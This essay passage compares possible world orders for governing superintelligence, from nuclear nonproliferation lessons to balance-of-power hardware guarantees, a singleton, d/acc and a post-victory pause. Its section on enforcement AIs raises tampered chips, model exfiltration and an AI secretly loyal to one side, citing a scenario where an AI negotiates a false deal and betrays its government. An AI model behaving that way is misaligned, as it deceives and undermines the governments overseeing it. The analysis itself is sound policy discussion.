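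The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections and can report violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes. Much of the pressure came from the United States, which in the 1970s pushed South Korea and Taiwan, both reliant on American protection, to give up work towards a bomb. Aschenbrenner is right to say, in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, that American military power ultimately backed the bargain, although American protection probably mattered as much as American threats.

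In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice.

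Inspections also failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. Inspectors uncovered most of it only after the Gulf War. The agency then drew up stronger inspection rules, but accepting them was voluntary. Sharing the benefits of nuclear technology also helped India develop a nuclear explosive, since it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Belfer Center (2025), in a joint report with two other institutes, describes the nonproliferation system as under strain.

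### What changes when the dangerous thing is software

Nuclear inspectors track material they can weigh, and they aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing. An AI model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which someone could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. An inventory wouldn't reveal the copying, because the original would still be there.

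AI also has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched far too weakly for a bomb, so inspectors can watch for enrichment above the level the stations need. A model good enough at biology to design vaccines may also be good enough to design a pathogen, and its owner can switch from one to the other by typing a different request.

Advanced chips resemble uranium in that inspectors can count them, but counting chips doesn't limit the models already in circulation. Better algorithms also make the same chips more dangerous over time, whereas plutonium doesn't become more explosive with age.

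The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a success by ordinary standards even though four countries with nuclear weapons are outside it. Other states can deter those four. An AI treaty with four exceptions might fail completely if one of them built a superintelligence that nobody could control or resist. It might also fail much faster. More than three years passed between North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty and its first test, and other governments still didn't stop it. In an intelligence explosion, they might have a few months to act.

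### One dominant coalition

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that the winning alliance of democracies lead the new order. The alliance would offer other countries shared benefits and a promise of non-aggression if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

If the alliance were strong enough, nobody could gain by attacking it, and it could inspect other countries and punish cheating. This is an advantage over the nuclear treaty, whose enforcers often disagreed. But nobody outside the alliance could inspect it or stop it from building something dangerous itself.

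Countries would also have reason to doubt an AI superpower's promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But a government asked to surrender its deterrent to an AI superpower would remember the case.

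Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, using robotic police, near-perfect lie detectors and AI that checked every citizen for dissent. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants people to be able to correct their errors. The coalition he proposes would have the same tools as the dictator, and whether it used them would depend on the laws and courts of its leading member. If those laws and courts failed, there would be no outside power to help.

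### A balance of power with guarantees

Several great powers could instead keep one another in check. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two kinds of guarantee that might make this safe. In a balance-of-power guarantee, states agree that none of them will get far ahead in AI. They could limit training and compute, share their best models, or let each bloc switch off much of the others' compute. In a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps its lead but promises not to threaten other states' independence. For example, it could agree not to build weapons that could neutralise their nuclear forces.

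The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it would have to give up less, but such a promise is very hard to check. A ban on large missile defences might work, since other states could see them, and the United States and the Soviet Union had such a treaty from 1972 to 2002. Unknown future technologies are a bigger problem, because inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system to be sure that nobody was inventing a new way to disarm a nuclear power.

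The weaker state also loses bargaining power over time. If it accepts a sovereignty guarantee and the leading state later finds a loophole, the weaker state will have much less power to demand a better deal. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states that are falling behind to push for a balance of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, so a guarantee has to come before the gap is wide.

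Aarne and Petrie also offer a simple model of whether two sides would keep an agreement. They assume that each side values winning the race 1.5 times as highly as keeping the present balance, and that breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10% is enough for both sides to keep the agreement.

In a rough calculation, the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. With a 75% chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125. Breaking it becomes worse than staying once the risk of catastrophe passes 11%. But if leaders think winning is worth three times as much as the present balance, the risk has to pass 56%. The agreement is therefore much safer between governments that are fairly content with the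 world as it is.

### Promises that AI helps to keep

AI could make such promises more believable in two ways. The less ambitious way is better monitoring. Governments resist inspections partly because an inspector who checks a base for violations also learns how to attack it. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether it found a violation, and then lose its memory of the rest. Barnett and Scher suggest a similar approach to protect privacy in domestic surveillance.

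The other way is to have machines enforce the treaty. Chips with hardware-enabled guarantees could block forbidden training, and changing the rules would require signatures from all the main powers. More ambitiously, rivals could jointly build an AI designed to enforce the treaty even if either government later ordered it not to. If the AI controlled enough weapons, neither side could withdraw and switch it off. This would solve the commitment problem, because a state that grew stronger could no longer break the treaty.

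But rules that chips enforce automatically can keep a country from responding quickly when its rival cheats. Under a treaty that relies only on inspections, a country that catches its rival cheating can resume its own work immediately. If its chips enforce the rules and it needs three months to remove the restrictions, a rival that has secretly escaped them gets a three-month head start. That would be enough time to gain a decisive advantage if doing so took two months. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, unless even a very short period of cheating could be decisive.

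Testing can't rule out tampering either. If inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 finished chips, they have a 63% chance of finding a compromised chip when there are 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance when there is one. A large secret training run would need many compromised chips, but copying a powerful model out of the system might need only one.

A treaty AI's hidden loyalty to one side would be hard to detect. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American AI negotiates a false deal with a Chinese AI, which later betrays its own government. To guard against this, each bloc could build its own enforcement AI, and both AIs would have to agree before either acted. Neither side could then use the system to attack the other, but an AI secretly loyal to one country could block every penalty against that country. The two AIs might also share a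 flaw if their developers had used similar training methods.

Monitoring is therefore the better place to start, because if an AI inspector makes a mistake, people can still investigate before anyone acts on it. An AI with an army and permission to ignore its governments has to be right from the beginning.

### A single world authority

The most general term for an order without rivals is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligence would qualify. A moral code would also qualify if enough people followed it and everyone else had an incentive to join.

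A singleton could enforce only a few rules and let people live in very different societies, much as citizens of a liberal democracy pursue different aims under one government. Its great advantage is that it could end arms races, since no independent powers would be left to race. It could also stop competition from pushing societies towards ways of life that nobody wanted, which a military truce wouldn't do.

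The same power makes a singleton dangerous. A badly governed country today may lose a war, lose its best people to other countries, or look so poor beside its neighbours that its citizens demand reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within itself to reduce this risk, but it could later reverse that decision. He thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable by letting it stop any opposition before it grew.

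Bostrom considers it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have grown from bands to states and international organisations. That trend is a weak guide to timing. Around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, fallen into barbarism after losing much of its population, or united under one government. None of these happened, largely because nuclear deterrence lasted. A singleton might also form only after a terrible war, too late to prevent it.

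### Dispersed power and strong defences

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes nearly the opposite. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Societies would speed up work on technologies that protect people, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software, and choose designs that don't need a powerful central authority. Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where attack is easy, people end up fighting until somebody strong takes charge.

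He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fails to spread because buildings already filter their air, people carry cheap virus detectors, and 60% of them wear masks or stay at home when a detector or test finds the virus. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut the infections they cause by 80%, the average falls to 0.78 and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, the average would be 1.56 and the disease would keep spreading.

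Dispersed power also protects against mistakes at the centre. Buterin points out that during the pandemic the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that covid was airborne. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. According to ForkLog, he also wants every serious project to plan how it will keep power from concentrating within it, just as it plans how to make money.

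Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up in every field, as it would have to once dangerous AI was widely available. They expect biological weapons to be especially hard to stop. The available defences might also be unpopular. If people could be safe from new pathogens only in sealed bunkers, or with tiny medical robots in their blood, most would probably rather stop anyone from making the pathogens.

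If superintelligence might be only a few years away, Buterin would begin with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and all the chips would stop if any one body refused. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the gains would offset a 90% cut in about two years, so the cut would be a brief emergency measure. The signature requirement would also be a large exception to decentralisation, since any one of three organisations could turn off most of the world's AI.

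### A gradual path to cooperation

A more optimistic version of dispersed power relies on AI to help people cooperate. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much time and money to find the right partners, work out what they want, negotiate terms and check that they keep their word. AI representatives could do much of this for people and governments. The resulting coalitions of people and AI systems could put some of their gains into shared defences, such as secure software and early detection of disease, which would make the coalitions safer and more attractive to join.

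This path is meant to prevent a single actor from taking over, and also to prevent competition among several actors from gradually forcing them all to give up safety and human control to keep pace. Its supporters expect AI to advance quickly but without one enormous jump, with several developers staying close together for at least a few more years. They accept that the path may not help much if an intelligence explosion comes soon.

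They also hope that rapid growth will make inequality easier to accept. If Alice has two units of wealth, Bob has one, and both double every year, Bob is always just a year behind. That may be fine for houses and medical care, but a year's military lead could be exactly what Bob fears. The gradual path therefore still needs guarantees between great powers, though better tools for bargaining and verification might help produce them.

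### The four orders compared

The table gives a judgement on how well each order would meet the six conditions if its supporters managed to set it up.

| Condition | One dominant coalition | Balance of power with guarantees | Single world authority | Dispersed power with strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain from striking first | Good once it dominates; poor before then, when rivals may attack to stop it | Good while everyone can retaliate; weak if technology shifts suddenly | Very good, as no rival armies remain | Good only where defence is easier than attack |
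| No secret dangerous AI | Good abroad; weak at home, where nobody can inspect the coalition | Fair, as rivals watch each other but could miss a small project | Good, except that nobody can inspect the authority | Poor without controls on chips, as many groups can develop AI |
| Defence keeps up with cheap weapons | Fairly good, as it can restrict materials in most countries | Fair, as rivals all fear terrorists but some states may stay out | Good, as the same rules apply everywhere | Promising for software; doubtful for biology |
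| Trustworthy enforcement AI | Uncertain, as one flaw could affect the whole system | Better, as rivals can test each other's systems | Uncertain, with no outside check | Better, as less depends on any one system |
| No capture by a faction | Poor, as taking over the leading state may be enough | Fairly good, as the other powers remain independent | Poor, as there is only one target | Good, unless a crisis lets a protector take over |
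| Mistakes can be corrected | Weak, as other countries have little influence | Fair, as states can try different policies but may veto changes to the treaty | Weakest, as no rival can offer an example or apply pressure | Good for local mistakes; poor for a disaster that spreads |

Concentrated power is better than dispersed power at preventing war and secret projects, but worse at preventing tyranny and correcting mistakes. A balance of power is the only candidate without a poor rating, but most of its ratings depend on inspections that don't exist yet. Combining the approaches looks more promising than choosing one. Several independent powers could jointly control advanced chips and the most dangerous biological materials, and leave most other things to national governments and local defences. Buterin's proposed emergency switch for chips partly follows this approach.

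### Stopping once one side has won

The world may end up with a dominant power anyway. One argument from 2026 is that this is likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, because hostile states are unlikely to keep developing more powerful AI indefinitely without one of them gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If so, the dominant power should not go on to build much more capable AI. The usual excuse for racing is that a rival might get there first, but by then no rival would be able to.

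The argument depends on the difference between keeping the peace and shaping the whole future. A large number of AI systems about as capable as the best human experts might be enough to enforce a ban on superintelligence and terrible weapons, a narrow task that people could understand. Building superintelligence would mean trusting each generation of AI to build a wiser and equally loyal successor, to the point where people could no longer follow the AIs' thinking. Pausing would put off this problem, which is much harder than enforcing a ban.

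The pause could last for several generations. One version would resume AI progress after 100 years and launch the first ship to settle other star systems after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against it when the time came. Fixed dates would make it harder for a comfortable ruling power to postpone progress indefinitely. According to the same argument, pausing before anyone dominates would be better still, so this later pause is a fallback for a world that has failed to agree on a treaty.

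A century is a long time to trust one coalition with a monopoly of force. If a faction had a 0.5% chance of capturing it each year, the chance of capture within 100 years would be 39%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 10%. A ruler who had captured the coalition could ignore the date for ending the pause. But such a ruler would be even more dangerous with a superintelligence, so the risk of capture is a reason to want strong checks on the coalition, not to hurry.

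The winners would also find it hard to stop. They would have just used AI that stayed loyal, despite many warnings that it wouldn't, to win an enormous contest, and their AI advisers might recommend going further. An agreement to pause would be much more credible if the coalition's members made it before winning, while they still needed one another's support.

### Stability and lock-in

The measures that prevent a catastrophe could also make a bad government permanent. Tyrannies have usually ended when a ruler died, soldiers changed sides, the people rebelled, another country won a war or the economy failed. A very stable order could rule out most of these endings. AI enforcers wouldn't change sides, no foreign army could invade, and surveillance could find a rebellion before it began. Rulers might also live much longer if AI produced medicines that greatly extended life.

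One way to reduce the risk is to give the enforcers as little to do as possible. Barnett and Scher ask how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable. An authority that controlled only advanced chips, a few biological materials and weapons of mass destruction would have no reason to read private messages or decide what schools taught. People could also have a guaranteed right to leave their country, which would preserve some of the pressure that emigration puts on bad governments. These limits would help only if the enforcement AI were unable to exceed them, since a government could easily repeal a limit that existed only in law.

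The procedure for changing the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. If ten powers must all consent to a change and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to a sensible one, it passes only 35% of the time. Requiring unanimity makes the system very hard for one government to abuse, but also hard to repair. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting rules for chips expire unless the powers renew them, leaving a basic set of rules that permanently protects some uses of computers.

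Even with an expiry date, one government could decide whether a ban on superintelligence survives. If renewal requires every government's agreement, a single refusal can end the ban and restart the race, but if the ban continues until all of them agree to end it, a single refusal can preserve it forever. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That made it more stable, but countries without nuclear weapons gave up a chance to demand faster disarmament in return for renewing it.

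A lasting order could keep the few bans that prevent irreversible catastrophe in force by default, while letting emergency powers such as surveillance expire unless a large majority renewed them. Some philosophers would go further and postpone every irreversible decision that survival doesn't require until after a "long reflection" in which humanity works out what it wants. Whoever held power during that period could still influence the answer, so the limits on that power would have to be in place before the reflection began.
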